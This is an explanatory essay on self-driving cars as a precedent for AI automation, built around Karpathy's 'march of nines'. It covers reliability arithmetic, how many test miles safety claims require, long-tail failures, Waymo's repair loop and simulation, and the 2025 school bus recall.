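# Self-driving cars and the march of nines as a precedent for AI automation

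## What the march of nines says and how self-driving got here

Carnegie Mellon University had a vehicle driving itself on roads in 1986, and by about 2014 one of Google's cars could drive a passenger around Palo Alto without a mistake. Yet most of the American cities that now have driverless taxis got them only in 2025 or 2026. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led the self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, calls the work in between a "march of nines". He explained the idea in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, and he expects AI systems that write software and do office work to require the same kind of work.

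The nines are the digits in a reliability figure. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three, so each further nine cuts failures to a tenth. Karpathy says a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine. A second, third, fourth and fifth have to follow, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". In about five years at Tesla, his team went through "maybe three nines or two nines", with more to go.

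Suppose one nine costs an amount of work W. Then n nines cost n × W and leave a failure rate of 10⁻ⁿ. For 100,000 attempts at some task, the claim comes to this:

| Nines | Share of attempts that work | Failures left | Failures this nine removed | Total work so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10,000 | 90,000 | W |
| 2 | 99% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 2W |
| 3 | 99.9% | 100 | 900 | 3W |
| 4 | 99.99% | 10 | 90 | 4W |
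| 5 | 99.999% | 1 | 9 | 5W |

The fifth nine takes as much work as the first, but in 100,000 attempts it removes only 9 failures, compared with 90,000 for the first. A team working on its fifth nine may therefore seem to outsiders to have stalled. If the product needs five nines, four-fifths of the work remains after a successful demonstration, which requires only the first nine.

Karpathy offered no measurements for his claim that each nine takes the same amount of work, which is a rule of thumb from his time in one company's programme. Later nines could well take more work, because the problems left after the early ones are mostly in the "long tail", the many kinds of situation that each occur rarely. They could also take less work as tools improve.

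Karpathy's rule is about the work each nine takes, so turning it into a forecast in years requires an assumption about how fast that work gets done. Two or three nines in five years is one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, four more nines after the demonstration would take roughly seven to ten years. This estimate holds only if the team does about the same amount of work every year. More engineers, or software that takes over part of the engineering, would shorten the time without contradicting the rule.

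### The gap between demonstration and product

Karpathy's own mistake shows how the first nine misleads people. Around 2014, as he recalls, a friend at Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, took him for a drive around Palo Alto. The drive was perfect, and he thought the product was very close.

One such ride is weak evidence of a car's reliability. If a car fails on one ride in ten, nine visitors in ten will have a perfect ride, and none of them can tell it from a car that fails once in 100,000 rides. Karpathy now says he is very unimpressed by demos. He is least impressed by those prepared for the occasion and slightly more impressed by those a visitor can interact with. Even then, the product still has to work in the real world, with what he called "all these different pockets of behavior that need patching".

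He calls the distance between the two the demo-to-product gap, and he finds it only where failures have serious consequences. He said that failures matter less in many jobs and in a lot of "vibe coding", in which a person tells a model what program to write and accepts the result without much checking. He groups software that a business runs in production with driving, since a single error in that software can open a security hole and leak the personal data of millions of people.

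By the same reasoning, AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, are already impressive but will also need many years before people can depend on them. In the interview, Karpathy spoke of a "decade of agents" in response to industry talk of a "year of agents". When asked why a decade, he relied mostly on intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field succeed and fail.

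He had two reasons for expecting a long wait, and only the second comes from self-driving cars. Early in the conversation he listed abilities that agents lacked, including lasting memory for what a user tells them and skill at operating a computer. More than an hour and a half later, he said the march of nines had also shaped his timelines. The march of nines applies to a system that already has an ability but exercises it unreliably. An agent that cannot do a job at all has not reached its first nine, and the driving record is little help in estimating how long that will take.

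Much also depends on what counts as an agent. Karpathy had in mind something like an employee or an intern. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) accepted that agents able to replace a human worker would not arrive in 2025, but noted that coding agents that run tools in a loop already had. Karpathy himself soon saw a change, and *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him telling people to look again "as of December", because agents had "really started to actually work". During the interview, Patel doubted that driving was a fair comparison, partly because today's models start with a general understanding that early self-driving cars lacked.

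### The terms

In supervised driving, the software drives while a human in the car watches and must take over when needed. In driverless operation, no human in the car is responsible for the driving. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, calls such miles "rider-only". How many nines a company needs before it can sell anything depends heavily on which of the two it offers, because an attentive human at the wheel can take over in most software failures, while a driverless car has nobody at the wheel to do so.

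The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere a human could). Level 1 automates either steering or speed. At level 2 the car controls both under constant human supervision. At level 3 the human can look away but must take over when asked. At level 4 the car drives itself within set limits and, if something goes wrong, brings itself to a safe stop without human help.

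Those limits make up the operating domain, which is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which a system may drive itself. For a robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers with no human driving it, part of the domain is a zone on a map. When Waymo opened in Las Vegas in September 2026, its zone ran up the Strip as far as Sahara Avenue (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). In October the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas where it already operated (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

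Developers add different kinds of road to a service's domain separately. Waymo had carried passengers on Dallas city streets since February 2026, and it planned a round of driverless freeway testing there as the last step before opening freeway rides to the public, according to its *From the road* (2026). Domains can also shrink. Waymo halted its freeway driving for more than two months in 2026 and resumed it only at the end of July. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the domain is specified, since a developer can improve the figure by leaving out the hardest roads.

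A disengagement happens when a test car's software hands control to the human driver or the driver takes it. The term applies only to cars with somebody at the wheel.

When a driverless car cannot determine what to do, it can request remote assistance from staff who answer its queries or, in some systems, steer it. Karpathy suspected that cars rely on this help more than passengers imagine, though he said he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo. "We haven't actually removed the person," he told Patel, saying that the person had been moved somewhere out of sight.

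Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, using figures that Waymo must file with the state's utilities regulator. That was about 4 stops per 100 rides, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. Waymo reported 201 collisions over the same miles, or 6.0 per million miles, counting any contact, however slight.

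These two rates also show that Karpathy's formulation leaves open what the percentage measures. Waymo's fleet had a little over two nines per mile that quarter if a failure means that the car needed help, but a little over five if it means that the car touched something. Any claim about how many nines a system has, or still needs, therefore has to specify the unit (a mile, a ride, a task) and the event that counts as a failure.

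### Eight dates

- 1986: Carnegie Mellon University demonstrates a truck that drives itself on roads. Karpathy uses it to show how far back the demonstrations go.
- 2009: Google begins its self-driving project. Coverager's *Waymo goes public in Phoenix* treats this as the founding of Waymo.
- About 2014: Karpathy takes his perfect ride around Palo Alto.
- October 2015: Steve Mahan, who is blind, rides through Austin in a small Google car with a top speed of 25 mph. Waymo (2020) calls this the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads. Given the two entries before it, that can only mean the first ride without a driver on board who could take over.
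- 2018: Waymo opens a ride-hailing service, Waymo One, to the public, with a safety driver in every car.
- Summer 2019: Waymo starts to drive a few hundred selected customers around suburban Phoenix without safety drivers. These riders had signed agreements not to discuss their trips in public, as Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) reported.
- 8 October 2020: Waymo opens driverless rides in the Phoenix area to all members of Waymo One, and over the following weeks to newcomers. Earlier that year only 5–10% of its rides had been driverless.
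- October 2026: Waymo operates in 15 US cities and lists 15 more as "up next", according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*.

### How long did it take?

The dates give very different answers, depending on when the clock starts and what stops it.

| Clock starts | Years to driverless rides for selected customers (2019) | Years to driverless rides for the Phoenix public (2020) | Years to service in 15 US cities (2026) |
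|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon's truck (1986) | 33 | 34 | 40 |
| Google's project (2009) | 10 | 11 | 17 |
| Karpathy's ride (about 2014) | 5 | 6 | 12 |

The demo-to-product gap should be measured from when the system first had about one nine at the task the eventual product performs. The 1986 truck is probably too early, since driving along a road is a much simpler task than carrying a stranger across a city. The founding of Google's project was not a demonstration. The ride of about 2014 fits best, though it is one man's recollection of one trip, and the cars may have been that good for some time before.

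The end date is harder to choose. By October 2020 the public in one part of Arizona could summon a car with no driver, so on a narrow reading the gap closed after six years. People in Denver and Tampa had to wait until September 2026, which makes the gap twice as long. A forecast for AI agents based on this precedent varies by the same factor. An agent that dependably handles one kind of office task for one kind of customer would correspond to Phoenix in 2020. The general-purpose employee Karpathy describes would correspond to a driverless service in far more than 15 cities.

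Karpathy rejects all of the end dates. When Patel asked why self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy objected that it was "not even near done". He would call it done when self-driving is so widespread that people no longer need to get a driver's license. He pointed out that Waymo had very few cars, was not yet economical, and still relied on human staff.

A year later, the complaint about scale is much weaker. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, by Hubbard's count. The complaint about money has held up better. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and other businesses, made an operating loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, as Hong reported. Not all of that loss can be attributed to Waymo.

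Self-driving cars also still encounter rare cases. In August 2026, as Waymo was sending more cars to more cities, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described cars that kept running into unexpected situations they had no script for. Waymo's timetable had promised a commercial service in London for September 2026, but in the middle of that month Popa found that no operator yet had permission to sell driverless rides to the public.

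## How many nines driving needs and how many miles prove them

Waymo compares its own record with a benchmark for human drivers in the cities where it operates, which it puts at 3.77 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. The number of nines is −log₁₀ p, where p is the chance that one unit of driving ends in such a crash. Per mile, p is 0.00000377, or about 5.4 nines. A crash is about ten times as likely on a ten-mile trip, so the trip has one nine fewer, 4.4. Over a year of 12,000 miles, p is about 4.5%, or 1.3 nines. In general, a unit k times longer has log₁₀ k fewer nines, as long as failures stay rare.

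More serious crashes are rarer, so matching human drivers on them takes more nines. Waymo's human benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or a death is 0.21 per million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Nines per mile | Nines per ten-mile trip | Nines per year of 12,000 miles |
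|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with an injury | 3.77 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| Death | 0.0109 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 |

Driving as well as a human therefore takes from 1.3 to 8 nines. Karpathy's rule still holds when the unit changes, because cutting crashes per mile tenfold also cuts them tenfold per trip and per year.

The human benchmark is uncertain by half a nine or more, depending on where and how it is measured. It is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, a difference of half a nine. Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 0.77 reported injuries per million miles is only a fifth of Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77, but the two measure different things. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways, adds an allowance for crashes not reported to the police, and counts vehicles in injury crashes, whereas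 the national figure counts injured people on all roads. For comparison, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 82% below its benchmark, an improvement of three-quarters of a nine.

### The rule of three

If a car's true injury-crash rate is r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without an injury crash is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). A record of n miles without one rules out, at 95% confidence, any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3.0, so the highest rate not ruled out is about 3/n. Kalra and Paddock write the same relation as C = 1 − Rⁿ, where R is the reliability per mile and C is the confidence.

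Turned round, the rule gives the number of event-free miles that a car needs to match a benchmark: three divided by the human rate.

| Event | Event-free miles needed | Time for 100 test cars | Time for Waymo's California fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with an injury | 0.8 million | 2 weeks | 2 days |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 14 million | 8 months | 6 weeks |
| Death | 275 million | 12.5 years | 2 years |

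The test cars run day and night at an average of 25 mph, as Kalra and Paddock assumed. The last column uses a rate of roughly 33 million miles per quarter, implied by the collision figures Hubbard reported for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo had driven a total of 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, so even a fleet of that size took years to drive the distance required by the test for deaths.

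These distances are minimums because they assume no crashes. A car that crashes as often as a human driver would average three crashes over the required distance and would pass only 5% of the time. A car with half the human crash rate would pass 22% of the time, and a car one nine better, with a tenth of the human rate, would pass 74% of the time. A single crash raises the upper bound on the crash rate from 3.0/n to 4.7/n, so the injury test takes about 1.3 million miles instead of 0.8 million.

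Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a car 20% safer than human drivers is in fact safer, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test detects the difference, takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the 100 test cars. If the car is only 5% safer, it takes 215 billion miles. Even these figures treat the human death rate as fixed and known, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

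"Driving to Safety" concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". Developers still can't drive enough miles before a launch to show that their cars cause fewer deaths. Detecting a 20% improvement in injuries takes far fewer miles, which the paper put at 161 million, and Waymo has since driven more than that. The paper assumed a fleet of 100 cars, more than any developer had in 2016.

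### What a software update does to the evidence

All of this assumes the same system drove all n miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test miles support a claim only about the version that drove them, because an update may remove some failures and introduce others. Frequent updates may make the required testing infeasible. According to the same paper, data from earlier versions is unlikely to help much with machine-learning components, because engineers cannot explain in enough detail how the models work.

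A developer that matched Waymo's California mileage and released a new version every month would collect about 11 million miles per version. That is more than enough to assess the rate of injury crashes, slightly too little for serious injuries and far too little for deaths. The miles would also come from cars already carrying passengers, so the developer could use them to check a version after release but not to decide whether to release it.

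Engineers need fewer miles if they already have some confidence in the car's safety from other sources, such as the design process. Suppose they are 90% sure before any road test that their car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Their odds are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so a clean record has to improve the odds only by a factor of 2.1. For deaths, that takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites this result from earlier work. The reduction comes entirely from the initial 90% confidence, which needs its own justification.

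A driving record does not transfer easily to the next version of the software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) considers a version A that needed 69 million miles to support a safety claim and a version B that engineers were 80% sure was safer than A. B needed 170 million miles of its own to support the same claim, because being 80% sure that B is safer than A is weaker evidence than the confidence in the design that A began with. If engineers were certain that B was at least as safe, all of A's miles would count for B. If they were 99% sure, B would in some cases need no new miles. The value of an old record therefore depends mostly on how well a developer can show, without driving, that an update did not make the car less safe.

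Changes outside the car raise the same problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through the example of a car that stays in one city while the seasons change, and examines how far miles driven before the change can support claims about the months after it.

### Why rare cases slow progress

Developers also need miles to find failures. But each extra hour of fleet driving brings mainly common situations, so rare ones become increasingly expensive to collect, according to *Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on building driving simulations from dashcam videos.

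How much test driving improves a car's safety depends on how many kinds of rare surprise the car faces. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles and drive a billion test miles. One car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. Its engineers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The other car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Its engineers see only 1% of them, and fixing all of those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) describes how a developer who relies only on test driving and fixing the failures found may never reach acceptable safety with a distribution like the second car's.

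In those examples, every kind of surprise is equally frequent. A more realistic car has a few common types of failure and many rare ones. In the invented example below, each row has ten times as many types as the row above it, and each type is a hundred times rarer.

| Failure types | Number of types | Each type occurs once per | Failures per million miles | Miles to meet nearly all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
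| Common | 10 | 10,000 miles | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Uncommon | 100 | 1 million miles | 100 | 3 million |
| Rare | 1,000 | 100 million miles | 10 | 300 million |
| Very rare | 10,000 | 10 billion miles | 1 | 30 billion |

The last column applies the rule of three again, since driving three times the average interval gives a 95% chance of meeting any particular type of failure. The car starts with 1,111 failures per million miles, or about three nines per mile, and the rare and very rare types cause 1% of them. After engineers fix the common types, 111 failures remain, and the rare and very rare types cause 10% of them. After they fix the uncommon types too, the 11 that remain are all rare or very rare. If every failure were an injury crash, the car would reach the human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles after about 130 million miles.

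There are many types of rare situation because ordinary things combine. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, give way if the person wants to cross, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. The software may recognize people, poles and stop signs reliably and still get one of these cases wrong. Combinations inside the software add more. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical car with 100 subsystems that fails when six of them interact. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six from 100.

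The invented example is too optimistic in assuming that engineers recognise a failure the first time they meet it and repair it without breaking anything else. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may bring diminishing returns, or may just make its failure rate go up and down. The example is also too pessimistic, because it gives every failure type its own repair, when a better general model might deal with thousands of types at once, including some that no test car has met. People learn to drive in under 100 hours (Liu and Feng, 2024, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*), so experiencing every rare case cannot be necessary in principle.

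Liu and Feng's argument explains why this is hard with current training methods. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters in a direction called the gradient, which it estimates by averaging over a batch of examples. Suppose that only a share ρ of the examples is relevant to safety and that the rest contribute noise that averages out to zero. They prove that if individual gradients are also about the same size in both groups, an estimate from all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance it would have without the noise from ordinary driving. Their 2022 draft gives one in a million as a typical value of ρ, which would make the variance at least a million times larger.

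They define rarity as −log₁₀ ρ, the same scale as nines, so the variance they describe as growing "exponentially" with rarity grows tenfold with each nine. A safer car worsens the problem because it produces fewer dangerous events to learn from. Training only on the relevant examples would avoid the problem, but developers first have to identify them. The network needs both crashes and near misses in which the car did the right thing.

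### Two curves of progress

In the invented example, each nine took ten times as many repairs and a hundred times as many miles as the one before, whereas Karpathy says each nine takes the "same amount of work". Let F₀ be the failure rate at the start. Under Karpathy's rule, the failure rate after an amount of work w is F₀ × 10^(−w/W), where W is the work that one nine takes. Under a power law, the failure rate after m miles is F₀ × (m/m₀)^(−a), where m₀ is the mileage at the start and the exponent a is larger the more the developer learns from further driving. Each nine then multiplies the mileage by 10^(1/a).

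| Nines per mile | Work on Karpathy's rule | Miles on a power law with a = 1 | Miles on a power law with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3W | 1 million | 1 million |
| 4 | 4W | 10 million | 100 million |
| 5 | 5W | 100 million | 10 billion |
| 6 | 6W | 1 billion | 1 trillion |

Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so a developer with an exponent of 0.5, as in the invented example, would need about as many miles as all Americans drive in four months to reach six nines.

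Karpathy's rule and the power law are hard to tell apart while a fleet is growing. If cumulative mileage doubles every year, a power law with a = 1 predicts one nine every 3.3 years, the same steady pace that constant work per nine would produce with a steady team. Once the fleet stops growing, nines keep arriving at the same pace under Karpathy's rule as long as the engineers keep working, but under the power law each nine takes much longer than the last.

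To test Karpathy's claim against the power law, a developer would have to publish failure rates by software version, along with the miles driven and engineering hours spent. The rates would have to cover one type of event in an unchanged operating domain and span at least two nines. Karpathy is right if the logarithm of the failure rate falls in a straight line against hours, and the power law is right if it does so only against the logarithm of miles. Single figures, such as the 2 disengagements per 100,000 miles that Liu and Feng's draft cites from California's 2021 reports, are not enough to tell which is right.

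The number of clean miles needed to prove reliability follows a power law. By the rule of three, each further nine takes ten times as many miles to confirm, however little work it took to achieve. A team can therefore keep to Karpathy's curve in its engineering and still fall further and further behind in proving the results.

### Average scores and extreme reliability

In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance (2022) asked why self-driving cars had made so much less progress than image and language models. Her main answer was that machine-learning benchmarks measure average performance, whereas a car has to match human drivers in the worst case. The best models score about 99.9% on a standard test of reading handwritten digits. The test cannot measure much beyond that, because it has only 10,000 images and a handful are ambiguous. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 10,000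 images would prove only 3.5 nines.

Vance estimated the reliability of human drivers from one death per 100 million miles, assuming 100 decisions per mile. This gives one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions, or ten nines, which she put at about five orders of magnitude better than a very good deep-learning model. Three years before Karpathy's interview, she wrote that each additional nine was typically "another unit of engineering effort".

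A commenter, ArthurB, replied that drivers make many more than 100 decisions per mile, but not 100 life-or-death ones, and can easily correct most of the wrong ones with another decision. If a driver makes Vance's 100 decisions per mile and gets one in 1,000 wrong, that is a mistake every ten miles. To match the human death rate, all but one in ten million of those mistakes must not be fatal. Vance's ten nines would then consist of three from deciding correctly and seven from keeping mistakes from being fatal. Another commenter credited the engineers who design roads and vehicles to tolerate mistakes, so some of those seven come from their work rather than the driver's.

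ArthurB is right about decisions, but a car still needs eight nines of reliability per mile, measured by deaths, to match human drivers. ArthurB's reply matters more for what engineers have to build. Software that misreads one camera image in 1,000 may be safe enough if it reads the next image correctly. Rare cases are dangerous largely because the software may misread every image of an unfamiliar object, and so never correct its first mistake.

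ArthurB also objected that the average includes drunk and tired drivers, and that a self-driving car should match an attentive one. That higher standard matters a great deal morally but changes the number of nines only slightly. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the figures that Kalra and Paddock cite, and removing all of those deaths would raise the human benchmark by about 0.2 nines.

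*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source research system for self-driving, in about 6,000 simulated runs. The simulator makes dangerous behaviour by other road users more frequent and then corrects the crash rate for this, which greatly reduces the simulated driving needed. The module's estimated crash rate was 4.16 per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate of 1.86 per million miles that the paper used for comparison. That is 2.4 nines per mile for the module and 5.7 for humans.

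The planner had an advantage over a complete car, because the simulator gave it the exact position of every object and the colour of the traffic lights. A complete car would add the errors of its own cameras and other sensors. On the other hand, some of the simulated crashes may not have been the planner's fault, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated traffic was. The estimate applies to a research program and provides little evidence about commercial robotaxis.

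## How developers find and fix rare driving failures

Developers fix rare failures through a repair loop that begins when a car behaves oddly on the road and ends when the whole fleet runs updated software. Waymo described its version in two posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The loop has seven steps, and something different slows each one.

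1. A car meets the situation and records it. Only more driving speeds this up. At the rate Waymo's fleet drives in California, a situation that arises once per 100 million miles will turn up about every nine months.
2. Waymo notices the event and sorts it. An AI model called the Critic reviews driving logs and flags poor behaviour, while riders and residents send in complaints. Engineers can then spend their time on the hardest cases. But the Critic and the driving software share an underlying model, so both may miss the same mistake.
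3. Engineers search the logs for similar events, helped by software that labels recordings automatically. A rare failure leaves few matches, and the search works only if the labels describe what went wrong.
4. Engineers build variants in simulation, for example by changing the weather or moving a pedestrian. What they can learn depends on how closely the simulator matches real sensors and real people.
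5. Engineers change the software. Waymo generates a better response to the flagged event and retrains the driving model on it. Finding the cause can take weeks when the fault lies in how two parts of the system interact.
6. Engineers rerun old cases to check that the change has not broken anything. Each added case takes more computing, and the tests miss any new fault that no old case triggers.
7. Waymo's safety staff approve the release, and the company installs it in stages and monitors the fleet. Confirmation is slow because, by the rule of three, it takes a long run of miles without a repeat.

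Waymo also runs a faster loop entirely in simulation, where it trains the driving software by reinforcement learning, using rewards and penalties for the software's actions. This loop doesn't have to wait for events on the road, but it can train the software only on situations the simulator produces.

According to Waymo, nothing can replace driverless miles, because human test drivers and simulators may mask situations that a car faces when it drives alone. Waymo has an interest in making this claim, since it has far more of those miles than its American rivals, but the school bus failures described below support it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* cites the same need for road testing as one reason self-driving took so long. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human in three hours, whereas Waymo had to test each stage of its software in field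 trials.

### From rules to learned models

Early self-driving software consisted of many specialised modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for reading traffic lights. Hand-written rules turned their results into driving decisions, and detailed maps showed the car where lanes and signals were. Engineers fixed a failure by writing a rule, adjusting a module or correcting the map. Each fix was easy to understand, but the pieces multiplied and interfered with one another. Waymo now considers that design unmaintainable at scale.

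During the 2010s, developers switched to deep learning for perception, the task of recognising what the sensors pick up. Engineers could then train a car to recognise an unfamiliar object by collecting and labelling examples, which shifted much of their work from writing code to gathering data.

Prediction and planning followed. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke described MotionLM, a 2023 Waymo model that is designed like a language model and treats road users' paths as sentences and small movements as words. Vanhoucke reported that such models perform better with greater size, more data and more computing power while running. Waymo (2024) quoted its head of research, Drago Anguelov, describing a single "Waymo Foundation Model" as an opportunity. By December 2025, the company said such a model was the basis of its driving software, its simulator and its Critic. Waymo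 trains large "teacher" versions, which are too big to run in a car, and then has smaller "student" versions learn from them.

Waymo trained part of the model using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, so it could draw on Gemini's knowledge of the world in rare cases. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on the road, where the model can suggest turning around even though the car has room to pass. The company has not published failure rates from before and after the change, so the size of the gain is unknown.

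Waymo relies on more than a single network. It still uses detailed maps, now as one input alongside the sensors, and separate software checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot start over when one does.

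### Generated simulation

Developers also moved from replaying recorded drives, in which other cars keep to their original paths whatever the software under test does, to closed-loop simulations, in which other cars react. Engineers can then see what happens after the car brakes or swerves. Waymo's World Model (Waymo, 2026), built on Google DeepMind's video-trained Genie 3, generates camera images and readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. It can simulate events that no Waymo car has encountered, including a tornado and an elephant in the road. Engineers can describe a scene in words, convert a dashcam video, or rerun a real drive with the car making a different decision.

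Generating a rare scene is much easier than making sure the car handles every version of it. Waymo's generated examples in February 2026 included a flooded cul-de-sac. In April, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. Waymo reported this to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On faster roads, the fault could cause cars to slow for deep water without stopping.

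Simulations can also be unrealistic. Sun and colleagues warn that the longer generated driving videos run, the more unrealistic behaviour and impossible physics they contain. Their own simulator models traffic directly, and they say it speeds up crash-rate estimates by 1,000 to 100,000 times. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 studies on rare cases and found that the gap between simulation and reality was a recurring limitation. It also notes that the leading companies keep much of their method secret, so outsiders can't count how many real failures simulation has prevented.

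### Learning to drive in a new city

If a car had to learn each city from scratch, the nines of reliability it reached in Phoenix would help little in Boston. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of what a car learns in one city carries over to another. A grant from Waymo funds the lead author.

They first trained a driving program to imitate human drivers in Boston. They then built a simulation of Singapore from its lane map, speed limits and traffic density, without using recordings of people driving there. In 25,600 generated scenarios, copies of the program drove all the cars and learned from one another's behaviour. A car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. A further penalty discouraged the program from straying too far from the human-like style it had learned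 in Boston. Training took the equivalent of 72 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip.

The researchers tested the programs on nine-second scenes from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left.

| Training | Share of runs that reached the goal | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation in Boston only | 42% | 0.68 |
| Imitation of 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55% | 0.70 |
| Imitation in Boston, then practice on the Singapore map | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |

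Across five training runs, the average failure rate fell from 57.7% to 7.7%, a gain of almost one nine. Most of the improvement came from cars staying on the road. The share of driving runs in which a car left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and the share with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The method also worked when transferred from Singapore to Boston, where the failure rate fell from 63.3% to 13.6%.

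The Boston program had to relearn how to handle local roads in Singapore, where extra practice on Boston's map helped much less than practice on Singapore's own. But its general driving style carried over. Cars that practiced in Singapore without the Boston imitation nearly always reached their goals but drove less like humans. Adding human recordings from Singapore improved the results only modestly.

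This is good evidence that relearning a city's layout can take few resources, but it covers only the first nine or so of reliability. The cars collided in 0.7% of nine-second runs, which is at least one collision every 21 minutes of driving. The simulation also gave the cars the positions of nearby vehicles and roads directly, and Wang and colleagues say that local customs remain hard to learn from a map. The experiment did not test whether rare failures fixed in one city stay fixed in another.

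### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and drove around the front of such a bus, near children who were getting off. A media report of the incident prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October, according to the agency's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

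Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new way to predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The older features had not caused this behaviour before this release, and whatever tests Waymo ran beforehand did not prevent it.

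Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, about a week after most of the fleet had received the release. Engineers traced the cause in October, and a safety committee approved an urgent, off-schedule update on the 30th. The update stopped cars from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus, and made other improvements around school buses. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

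The Austin school district had a higher count. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the updates were in place, although some cars did not receive the update until the 17th. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school travel hours. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused because it believed the update was enough.

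In December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that two or three more violations followed, bringing the total to 24 by mid-January. The total had risen by five in eight weeks, or about one per school week excluding holidays. Five events are too few to show that the update reduced the rate.

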